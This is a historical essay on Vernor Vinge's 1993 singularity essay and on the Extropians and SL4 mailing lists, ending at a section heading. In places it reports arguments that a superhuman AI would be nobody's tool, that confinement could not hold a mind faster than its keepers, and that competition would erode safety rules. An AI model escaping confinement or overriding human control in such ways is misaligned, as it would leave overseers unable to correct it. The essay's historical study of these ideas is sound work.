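# Vinge's 1993 singularity essay and the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1993 to 2004

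## The people, the two mailing lists and the surviving records

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create an intelligence greater than their own, after which their existing models of the future no longer apply. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 essay, where he predicted the event within thirty years. Over the next decade, enthusiasts for future technology argued about it by email, at first on the Extropians list, run by a small Californian organisation called the Extropy Institute. From 2000 they also used SL4, a smaller list that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up specifically to discuss the singularity. Yudkowsky at first wanted people to build superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, as soon as they could. By 2004 he expected such a mind to disregard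 human beings unless its makers took great and specific care. It is harder to tell how far the other members came to share his view, partly because of the state of the records.

### Vinge, von Neumann and Good

Vinge (1944–2024) taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction on the side. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of Omni, a popular science magazine, his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole because nobody before the transition could see what lay beyond it.

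The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word "singularity" in 1958, in a tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann had come nearer to them in a 1948 lecture on automata, where he argued that a machine below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above that level could reproduce itself or even build something more complex. Ulam did not report von Neumann connecting this argument to the singularity.

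The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war, supplied the missing mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and said it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good did not explain how to meet that condition. Vinge cited both men in 1993, and ten years later much of the argument on the lists was about Good's condition.

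### The Extropy Institute and its list

Max More, an English philosophy student in Los Angeles, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute a few years later. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, a loose name for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The movement had its own customs, some half in jest. A 1995 profile in the Ottawa Citizen describes Extropian T-shirts, a handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!", and mentions that More had changed his name from Max O'Connor.

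The August 1992 version of More's *Extropian Principles*, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, opens with "Boundless Expansion": more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of natural and social limits. The other four principles are self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. More took the last from free-market economics. It is the claim that good arrangements arise from many people's free choices and do not need a central planner, and it made most early Extropians libertarians of one kind or another. People who believe in spontaneous order also tend to distrust a plan for the singularity in which one project builds one machine that then settles everything, and several list members later raised this objection with Yudkowsky.

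The contents of Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) give a fair idea of the range of Extropian interests. The issue opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec on "pigs in cyberspace", followed by Hal Finney on private electronic cash, Max More on technological self-transformation, an interview with a software designer, and J. Storrs Hall on computers made by nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. The mailing list also regularly discussed cryonics, which is freezing the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and uploading, which is copying a human mind into a computer that then runs it. Superintelligence was one topic among these, and many members did not consider it the most urgent.

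On a 1990s email list, a subscriber sent a message to one address, and a program copied it to everyone else on the list. People replied under the same subject line with "Re:" in front, quoted the passage they were answering, and wrote their response beneath it, so an argument could run for weeks and include anyone who wanted to join. Volume varied greatly. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, passed on the list's automatic report for the end of May 1994, which counted 24 messages from 21 people, and remarked to a former member how quiet the list had become since he left. The surviving archive from the later 1990s onwards averages about 45 messages a day.

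Several of the writers matter for what follows:

- Max More ran the Institute and, for a while at least, wrote more of the list by volume than anyone: in the quiet spell that Wilson recorded, 18 per cent of the text was his.
- Robin Hanson, an economist, was the list's most persistent sceptic about sudden change.
- Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, often restated a quarrel more clearly than the people having it.
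- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then studying in London, later wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student of computational neuroscience, kept one of the main websites on transhumanism, the wider movement for improving human beings by technology.
- Eugene Leitl, a chemist in Munich, thought superintelligence both likely and dangerous.
- Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, had no university education and was a teenager when he began to post.

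More claimed, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter written long afterwards, that most of present-day transhumanism grew out of the Extropians, and he counted Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants. He has an interest in the claim, but the names on the old messages confirm that both men took part.

### From the Extropians to SL4

Yudkowsky admired the Extropians list but found it frustrating. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, credited it with "sparkles of concentrated future shock" and set out three complaints he had heard repeatedly. Members did not talk enough about what to do now, none of them had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor. His remedy was a second list for singularitarians, people who think the singularity desirable and work to bring it about. He approved each member himself, but said he would relax the standard of dedication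 for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest. He intended most posts to be announcements. He barred debate on whether a future is desirable in principle, along with nearly all philosophy and ethics, and referred people who wanted those subjects back to the Extropians.

SL4 started the next year and allowed the discussion that the singularitarian list excluded. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale that Yudkowsky published in 1999 to sort people by the future technology they could contemplate calmly.

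| Level | What a person at this level takes in stride | Typical members, in Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyday present technology | Most people |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Programmers, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
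| 4 | The singularity, superintelligence, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky thought that one could safely explain to people an idea one level above their own on the scale, but that an idea two or more levels above would frighten them. *yudkowskys scale of future shock levels*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". As a test, lower levels should seem boring to them and higher ones flaky. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, in October 2000, Yudkowsky objected that almost everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant what no longer shocked them. He accepted the new use graciously and promised to revise the document at some point. The scale flatters those at the top, because it ranks a person who is calm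 about the singularity above one who is alarmed by it. It also has no place for somebody who understands the idea and thinks it mistaken.

When exactly SL4 began is a small puzzle. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a volunteer-written chronology, puts the first email on 6 February 2000. The same chronology has the singularitarian list starting on 11 March 1999, which is almost certainly wrong. Yudkowsky did write "Sunday, March 11th" in the charter, but he wrote it in April, in a message that announced the launch for 11 April, and of the two dates only the April one was a Sunday. So the February date for SL4 deserves some caution too. A firmer date comes from the list's own traffic. Greg A (2000), in *Re: washington post article*, replied on 2 April to a message that another member had sent to the SL4 address on 12 March 2000. SL4 was therefore running by that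 day, and early February is plausible. (The message of 12 March reproduced a newspaper report on Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might bring about "something like extinction". Members met the case for alarm very early.)

On 5 February 2000 Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, asked the Extropians whether a moderated version of their list existed. He wanted one without, among others, the "area 51 debutantes" (Assange 2000). SL4 opened the next day, if the date in Timelines is right. Only the timing connects his request to the founding of SL4, and Yudkowsky had been making the same complaint for a year.

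Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. In practice, the list was moderated and favored advanced topics over repeating the basics. Newcomers were less welcome than on the older Extropians list. An SL4 web page from about 2004 described the chat room as friendlier and "sometimes" open to beginners, unlike the mailing list.

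The two lists shared many people. A former member, in *my recollection of how this all got started*, remembers SL4 as a split from the Extropians for those who wanted to talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. The split was friendly, and the Extropy Institute lent SL4 its server for the first online chat in 2002. The SL4 page of about 2004 mentions "considerable overlap" between the people who frequented the two organisations' chat rooms. In *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky offered to move a discussion from a third list to SL4 or, failing that, to forward his message to both SL4 and the Extropians. These records don't give a count of shared subscribers, but they show that agreement between the two lists is weak evidence, because the same few people may well have been behind it on both.

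By then Yudkowsky was also a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which he had co-founded in July 2000. So he set the rules for SL4's discussions of his own organisation's plans.

### What survives

Members disagreed about whether anyone had kept the early Extropians posts. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, quoted an older member, Harvey Newstrom, who recalled that the list had once been for paying members only, that it forbade them to copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky was distraught and compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him the same day to relax, and said that he had practically all of the posts, back to the beginning "in 1991 or 1992", and believed that at least two others did too.

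More was in a position to know, but any such copy is private, and Newstrom's rule against copying would cover everything from the years of paid membership. The public archives start in about 1996. Vinge gave his essay in March 1993, so almost all of the list's first reactions to it predate them. Anybody writing about those reactions has to rely on memory or on the occasional message that someone forwarded elsewhere, as Wilson did with his statistics.

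The Extropians list is well documented from 1996 onward. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who took part in the discussions, keeps a mirror of the archive, and a newer project, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, makes it searchable by author, thread and topic. The archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over eight years. After technical trouble the list moved to a new platform, where it still runs. Adrian Tymes, who posted on both platforms, estimates that the new archive begins about a year and a half after the mirror ends. The magazine's own publisher had a slow and broken site when the LessWrong user Deku-shrub assembled most of the issues from 1988 to 1996 from other copies. SL4, long dormant by 2011, is harder to access than its parent list. Its messages survive in copies of the old website, including a mirror from July 2013.

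All this limits what one can say about "the list" as a whole. The two thousand authors averaged 65 messages each, but that average combines people who posted daily for years with people who wrote once. Subscribers who only read left no trace. Later readers also tend to encounter the discussions through selections. They usually find the September 1998 debate with Vinge through Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a page of fifteen posts by eight people. Hanson wrote four of the posts. On SL4, moderation narrowed the selection further.

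The active members did not agree either. In September 2000 Yudkowsky remarked that the singularitarians had found a way past the dangers of nanotechnology through superintelligence. Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, answered that instead of dying from a thousand cuts "you vanish in the maw of the Behemoth". Both men were regulars writing to the Extropians list, so a historian who quoted only one of them could make the list look either eager or afraid that autumn.

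In the 1999 charter, Yudkowsky asked members to hold a vote, and to get at least 80 per cent support, before anyone wrote a sentence that began "Singularitarians believe" or similar. Without such a vote, a thread is evidence of what its participants thought, but very weak evidence of what the other subscribers thought.

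## What Vinge argued in 1993

Vinge first gave the essay as a talk at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He told the audience that the human era had little more than thirty years left. The participants met at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, and Vinge and Moravec were two of the four invited speakers. NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the catalogue record of the event, describes the symposium's purpose as fresh thinking about the technology for exploring space "over the next thousand years".

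In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge gave everyone permission to copy the whole text, and he kept it on his university website. A shorter version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), came out that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine with roots in the counterculture. It lacks two of the more hopeful passages, so a reader's impression of the argument could depend a little on which version they found first.

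### Four routes and a date

Vinge compared the creation of superhuman intelligence to the rise of human life on Earth, and saw four ways in which it could happen:

- People might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any human.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
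- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He counted the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but they are less independent than their number suggests. By his own account, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in a later anthology, he added that the fourth also depends on it indirectly (Vinge, 2013, *Technological Singularity*).

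Vinge based his forecast mainly on the remarkably steady rate at which hardware had improved for several decades. He cited Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) for the trend and offered no calculation of his own. He concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within the next thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years to keep his own date from sliding forward in the same way: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

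The essay therefore contains two forecasts that are easy to confuse. In the abstract, Vinge said that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by March 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the body, he was more tentative, saying only that he would be surprised if the event fell outside a given range of years. He attached no probability to either forecast.

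### The runaway and the opaque wall

Vinge argued for a runaway by comparing how fast natural selection, humans and machines can solve problems. Natural selection can test designs only in the world itself, by letting animals live or die. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. The new minds would then make better minds on a shorter time scale, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

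Vinge's argument for a runaway depends on the time between generations getting shorter. Suppose the first smarter-than-human mind needs two years to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. The waits are then two years, one year, six months and so on, and they never total more than four years, however many generations there are. Now suppose instead that each improvement is harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel out the designer's greater ability. The wait stays at two years, and progress is steady, with no runaway. Vinge gave no argument against the second case and left skeptics to make one for it. He wrote that there "seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent minds at a still faster pace.

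In a panel discussion at the symposium, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. According to the transcript in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), Vinge replied that one might have to weaken the word "design". Programmers would let their tools produce partial solutions, then keep what worked and do more of it, without understanding every step. They would not understand the finished mind either, just as parents don't fully understand their children. He meant this as a reason to think the project possible, but it is also a reason to worry about what the finished mind would want.

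Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb. His claim that the old models would fail is about what people can know, and he came to it as a novelist. Writers of hard science fiction, who try to work out concretely what technology will do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to place incomprehensible beings millions of years away. Now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall. Roughly, the problem is that an author cannot work out what a character far cleverer than the author would do.

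Vinge did not treat the wall as completely opaque, although on a strict reading it hides good outcomes as thoroughly as bad ones. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event, or a day or two, but he used many of them. He also admitted that, for all his optimism about technology, he would sometimes prefer to look at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

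### The signs he expected first

Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get favorable press for a while. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-level machine before hardware matched the brain, and that the software would then take many false starts. Self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. His forecast thus included a period of disappointing results from such computers, which critics could count as a refutation only if it lasted a long time.

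In the meantime he expected symptoms. Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, an ever smaller elite would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would at last come true. Artists in other fields would run into the novelists' problem. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to draw anything spectacular once commonplace technology could produce every visible effect. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began to write, a radical idea took decades to reach the general culture, and by 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months. (He allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.)

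Vinge thought that these signs would give little warning. The event would probably move faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He gave no figure of his own for the speed in 1993, but he cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", in which the major changes take a matter of hours. He added the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" in notes in 2003. He wrote there that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century, and that a hard takeoff would be very difficult to plan for. He thought the most nightmarish kind of hard takeoff would come out of an arms race between two states, each with its own Manhattan Project for superhuman power.

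### How it might fail to happen

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen, and he described what that would look like. He mentioned the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued that machines cannot think, but he spent more time on hardware. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, which made supercomputers, had held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. The participants generally agreed that a mind does not need a biological brain, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. The last column below is calculated by assuming that computing power doubles every two years, a figure Vinge did not give.

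| View at the 1992 workshop | Distance from the largest computers of 1992 to the brain | Year of equal power |
|---|---|---|
| One minority | At most a factor of 1,000 | 2012 or earlier |
| Majority, following Moravec | Ten to forty years | 2002 to 2032 |
| Another minority | As much as a factor of 10 billion | About 2058 |

The second minority suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than people generally believe. If they were right, Vinge thought, the singularity might never come. Engineers need ever better automated tools to design ever more complicated chips, and if the tools could not keep up, hardware performance would level off, in the early 2000s by his guess. People would own very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". They would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent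 had predicted in 1969.

Ten years later, Vinge decided that he had left out the strongest objection. Even with enough hardware, people might be unable to organise it into a mind, because the software is too complex for them. In the 2003 notes he put this as a half-serious law that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then improve software by the same fixed amount. Exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear improvement in software, and there would be no runaway. He repeated the law in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005).

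In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how such a failure might unfold. Large software projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers stop asking for faster chips because nobody can use them properly. Manufacturers slow down, and hardware stagnates although no physical barrier is in sight. He called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". The 1993 essay remarks only that the software would be tricky, so the software objection, if credited to Vinge, dates from 2007.

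### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He held that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a law against such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

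A few pages earlier, Vinge had insisted that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, in which case the winner of the race would not obviously gain anything. His argument still holds because he applied it to "every advance in automation", not only the last one. Each earlier step benefits whoever takes it, and he had already said that researchers may not recognise the last step when they take it. But the argument then depends on governments being unable to tell which step is the dangerous one. If they could, they would all have the same reason to avoid it, and a ban would be in each one's interest as long as the others kept to it. Vinge did not discuss whether they could check on one another.

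The panel discussed similar questions. Carol Stoker, a planetary scientist at NASA, asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business. Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, answered that there was a competition to get to "this place you don't want to go", and began to say what happens to those who do not get there first. Stoker interrupted him, and no one returns to the point in the NASA transcript.

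If people cannot prevent superhuman machines, they might still make them safe. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, proposed confining them or binding them with rules, so that people could examine their results before using them. Vinge doubted that physical confinement would work against a mind much faster than its keepers. He objected to rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, on economic grounds. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous machine. On the panel, he similarly remarked that the first successful robots would likely be those whose creators had a motive for making them competitive.

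Vinge asserted this trade-off between safety and ability without demonstrating it. The trade-off is plausible when rules forbid a machine to do what it would otherwise do, because every prohibition removes an option. It is less obvious when the machine's own goals make prohibitions unnecessary, a possibility Vinge barely considered. He did find the Asimov dream "a wonderful one". He pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, able to grant every safe wish and still have nearly all its time free, and a universe "filled with benevolent gods". He added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. This passage is the first of the two missing from the magazine.

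### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would live through about nineteen thousand years in a week, and he guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, though he could not say precisely how. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He thought "a thousand years of doggy living" would not produce any human insight unless somebody first rewired the dog.

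Vinge believed that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the singularity. This distinction creates a problem for his argument, because the runaway begins with faster thinking, and his dog example shows that faster thinking may bring no progress. Presumably the weak kind could lead to the strong kind because humans, unlike dogs, can try to work out how a mind functions and build a different one. A fast human-level mind could try this too. Whether it would succeed is the same question as whether the waits between generations get shorter, and Vinge left it open in both places.

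### How bad, and how good

Vinge wrote that the posthuman era could be "pretty bad". One possibility was the physical extinction of the human race. Drexler had suggested another, that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to consider how people treat animals.

Vinge argued that a posthuman world would still have work for minds of roughly human ability, inside machines or as parts of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be very human-like, yet so devoted to a single task that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. None would have to be flesh and blood, but they might still be the nearest thing left to what we call human. This unpleasant prospect could come about without any hatred of humanity, if the larger minds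 simply found human-level minds useful.

He contrasted this with a rule he attributed to Good, though he could not find the source, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He thought the idea was wonderful and paradoxical, but most of his friends did not believe in it because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain by following it. He suggested that if humans managed to follow it anyway, that might be some evidence that such kindness is possible in this universe. The magazine version also omitted this passage.

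Vinge then qualified his claim that nobody can prevent the singularity. He argued that people start it, and compared this to the way small things trigger even the largest avalanche. In his view, people have some freedom to set the initial conditions and make things go less badly than they otherwise might. He added that the right nudge may not be clear.

His own candidate was intelligence amplification (IA), raising human intelligence through networks, interfaces or biology instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely easier, because in human beings evolution has already solved the hardest problems. It was also under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He reckoned that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

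Vinge proposed several projects, some of them simple. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer. He also wanted programmers to write software that draws on an artist's taste, decision systems in which the user and the program guide each other, and tools that make a committee more effective than its members. The Internet was progressing fastest, he wrote, and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". Direct links to the brain were further off. A link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who would otherwise have to choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Vinge also suggested giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

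Vinge had hoped this survey would turn up some clearly safer approaches, but he reported that it had not. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his early readers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolutionary baggage make humans see competition as deadly, and that a creature built from nothing might turn out kinder than one "based on fang and talon". He still held this view in *The Technological Singularity*. Vinge (2010) wrote that many enthusiasts regard intelligence amplification as the safe and comforting path, but that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded".

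In the last part of the essay, Vinge supposed that everything went well. Humans would become their own successors, those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and people could live as long as the universe lasts. He still found this future disturbing. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop more than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it started as. If minds could copy, merge and resize themselves, the idea of a separate self would also weaken. This future could fit "our happiest dreams", but it also closely resembled his worst case, since in both the familiar human being became part of something else. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, although he thought some ethics would still apply.

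Enthusiasts and worried readers could therefore both quote the essay accurately. Enthusiasts could cite the benevolent gods, the immortality and the assurance that the singularity would come anyway, while worried readers could cite the possible extinction of humanity, the use of human-like minds as components and the doubt that any safeguard would survive competition. Vinge did not propose slowing down. He said expressly that he did not want AI research to receive less money, and if a ban only hands the lead to somebody else, slowing down was not an option. His remaining practical advice was to influence how the singularity begins, which suits people in a hurry to build it as well as people who are afraid of it.

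### The dates since then

Vinge never moved his range of dates by more than a year. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reports that when his wife, Natasha Vita-More, interviewed Vinge in 1997, he gave the range as 2004 to 2030 and said that he did not regard the event as a certainty. In his 2003 notes he called the original dates still reasonable. The novelist Bruce Sterling attacked them in a 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Sterling said that it was almost 2005 and the world was "still intelligible". He also complained that nobody had defined the "magic term 'intelligence'", and that without a definition it is easy to divide by zero and get infinite speed. His first point was premature, because 2005 was only the earliest date that would not have surprised Vinge, but his second is harder to answer from the 1993 text.

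In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined elderly nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking where the singularity was. He still thought it the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe. By 2010 friends were asking whether it was on schedule, and he told them it was. The largest computers had reached petaflops, a million billion operations per second, and he judged that hardware was still following Moravec's projection. So hardware had not levelled off in the early 2000s, as he had said it would if the singularity were not going to happen.

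As of October 2026 the singularity in Vinge's sense has not happened. The thirty years given in the abstract ended in March 2023, and the human era had not ended. His range runs to 2030, so it is neither right nor wrong yet. He set no threshold, so people may well disagree about when the singularity has happened. Someone at the 1993 panel asked how human beings would recognise a higher intelligence, and Moravec said that it would beat them, in business for instance. Krueger recalled that people had refused to call chess solved while one player on Earth could still beat the computer, though he had been willing to concede the point twenty years before. But Vinge meant more than a machine that wins at particular tasks. He meant a greater intelligence that takes over from humans in driving progress and makes the old models useless. Because he expected the decisive step to surprise even the people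 who took it, its absence in 2026 is weak evidence about whether it will come by 2030.

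## The case for building superintelligence quickly, 1993 to early 2000

Many Extropians of the mid-1990s already wanted what Vinge thought a benevolent superintelligence could provide. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the Observer, McClellan (1995) described a Sunday in Los Angeles with a young man called Jay Prime Positive, who talked about the body he would like after uploading his mind. McClellan wrote that Extropians wanted to be immortal, to travel through space and time, and to privatise the oceans and the air. Nobody could expect ordinary research to achieve all this in one lifetime, but a mind that invented things far faster than people do might. Extropians could hope for all of it from one event, the singularity, and Vinge had predicted when it would come.

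Some enthusiasts began to work out how to reach the singularity. In *Paths to the Singularity*, Clemmensen (April 1996) defined it, went through the ways it could come about and favoured one class of them. He thought that people first needed new peripherals, the devices that connect a user to a computer, but he soon changed his mind. He later lost the paper, but the Australian novelist Damien Broderick had kept a copy and posted it to SL4 in 2002.

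Yudkowsky came to the idea of a singularity through Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled growing up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's popular book about scientists with outsized ambitions, and wanting to build his own planet and explore the galaxy as an upload. Then he borrowed *True Names* from a library and read a sentence on page 47 about human history arriving at a kind of singularity. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he had found his life's work.

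On 18 November 1996, some months after reading the book, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth" and said that it included the Interim Meaning of Life, which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The copies of the essay that readers usually find are revisions from 2000 or later and refer to the Singularity Institute, which did not exist in 1996, so the announcement is better evidence of what he thought that autumn.

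### Objections in December 1996

Two weeks after the announcement, some members complained about the amount of singularity talk on the list. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, quoted Sandberg, who said he hated "this silly meme" in what he called his bi-monthly outburst. Sandberg allowed that the idea fitted some trends, but he saw no more support for it than for the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and he asked for a well-researched paper. Forste compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. He added that nobody agreed on what the singularity was or when it would happen, and that even people who agreed on its meaning disagreed about whether it would be good.

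Yudkowsky answered the same day. He separated the problems people had to solve before the singularity, such as AI and nanotechnology, from those they could leave until afterwards. The later problems included whether the singularity is a good thing and whether the "Powers" (a word from Vinge's fiction for superintelligent beings) would be ethical. He thought people needed only rough answers for now, and his were "Almost certainly" to the first question and "of course" to the second. He advised making transhumans as soon as possible, because they would "handle everything else".

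Part of his evidence was personal. He had once spent days on a program that kept crashing, then fixed it in about fifteen minutes when his mind was working better. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times. A member who wrote as Twirlip of Greymist doubted that anyone could extrapolate from this experience, because the improvement might level off at some universal point.

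Members also disagreed about how the idea affected people who believed it. Peter McCluskey found it one of the strongest motives he knew. He wrote that the more sudden the transition, the easier it is to imagine one person determining whether future beings are friendly or hostile. Sandberg guessed that 95 per cent of people would freeze up, and would probably ask their politicians to prevent the singularity. McCluskey admitted that the idea had made him more complacent about cryonics research. Leitl took this as proof that the idea was harmful, and asked where McCluskey, on his deathbed, would find a decent method of cryonic freezing if the singularity came late.

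These messages come from a handful of people in one month, but they show that hurrying to build superintelligence was controversial on the list from the start. Most of the critics objected to poor evidence, religious fervour or idleness. McCluskey did mention the possibility of hostile machines, but he treated it as a reason to get involved.

### From objective value to a duty to build

On 3 December 1996 Yudkowsky gave Twirlip a moral argument. He used the example of a person who crosses a room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. Asking what each goal is for usually leads to one that evolution or upbringing put there without any justification. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself, rather like a First Cause in arguments about why anything exists. Such a goal would hold for every mind. Since he could not find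 it himself, he adopted the interim goal of finding it through the singularity.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, gave a fuller version, which he attributed to "Eliezer1997", his name for his younger self. Put in order, and with one step that he had left unstated, it runs as follows:

1. Either some things are objectively worth wanting, or nothing is.
2. If some things are, human beings have argued for about 2,500 years without settling which, and a superintelligence would do better.
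3. Once it knew what was right, it would do it.
4. If nothing is objectively worth wanting, all outcomes are equally good, and building a superintelligence loses nothing.
5. So building one is right if anything is.

He warned readers that he did not trust his own reconstruction, and asked them not to make him reread his old writing. His reconstruction mostly matches that writing. The First Cause comparison is in the message of December 1996, and so is a rough form of the fourth step. He wrote there that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, if the Powers ground people up for "spare atoms". The more careful form is in a long essay he posted on 7 September 1998. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless, but said the possibility "cancels out" when one decides where to put one's effort.

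Let *p* be the probability that objective value exists. If it does, building superintelligence has value *B* and not building it has value *N*. If it does not, both choices are worth zero, so the advantage of building is *p* × (*B* − *N*). Its size depends on *p*, but whether it is positive depends only on whether *B* is larger than *N*. Somebody who thinks objective value has a 1 per cent chance of existing should therefore act like somebody who is almost certain of it. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that his dedication hardly changed as the probabilities of the various outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent, which he valued because it let him weigh arguments calmly.

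But the calculation does not show that *B* is larger than *N*. The argument depends on the second and third steps to establish that.

### Would it find the right answer?

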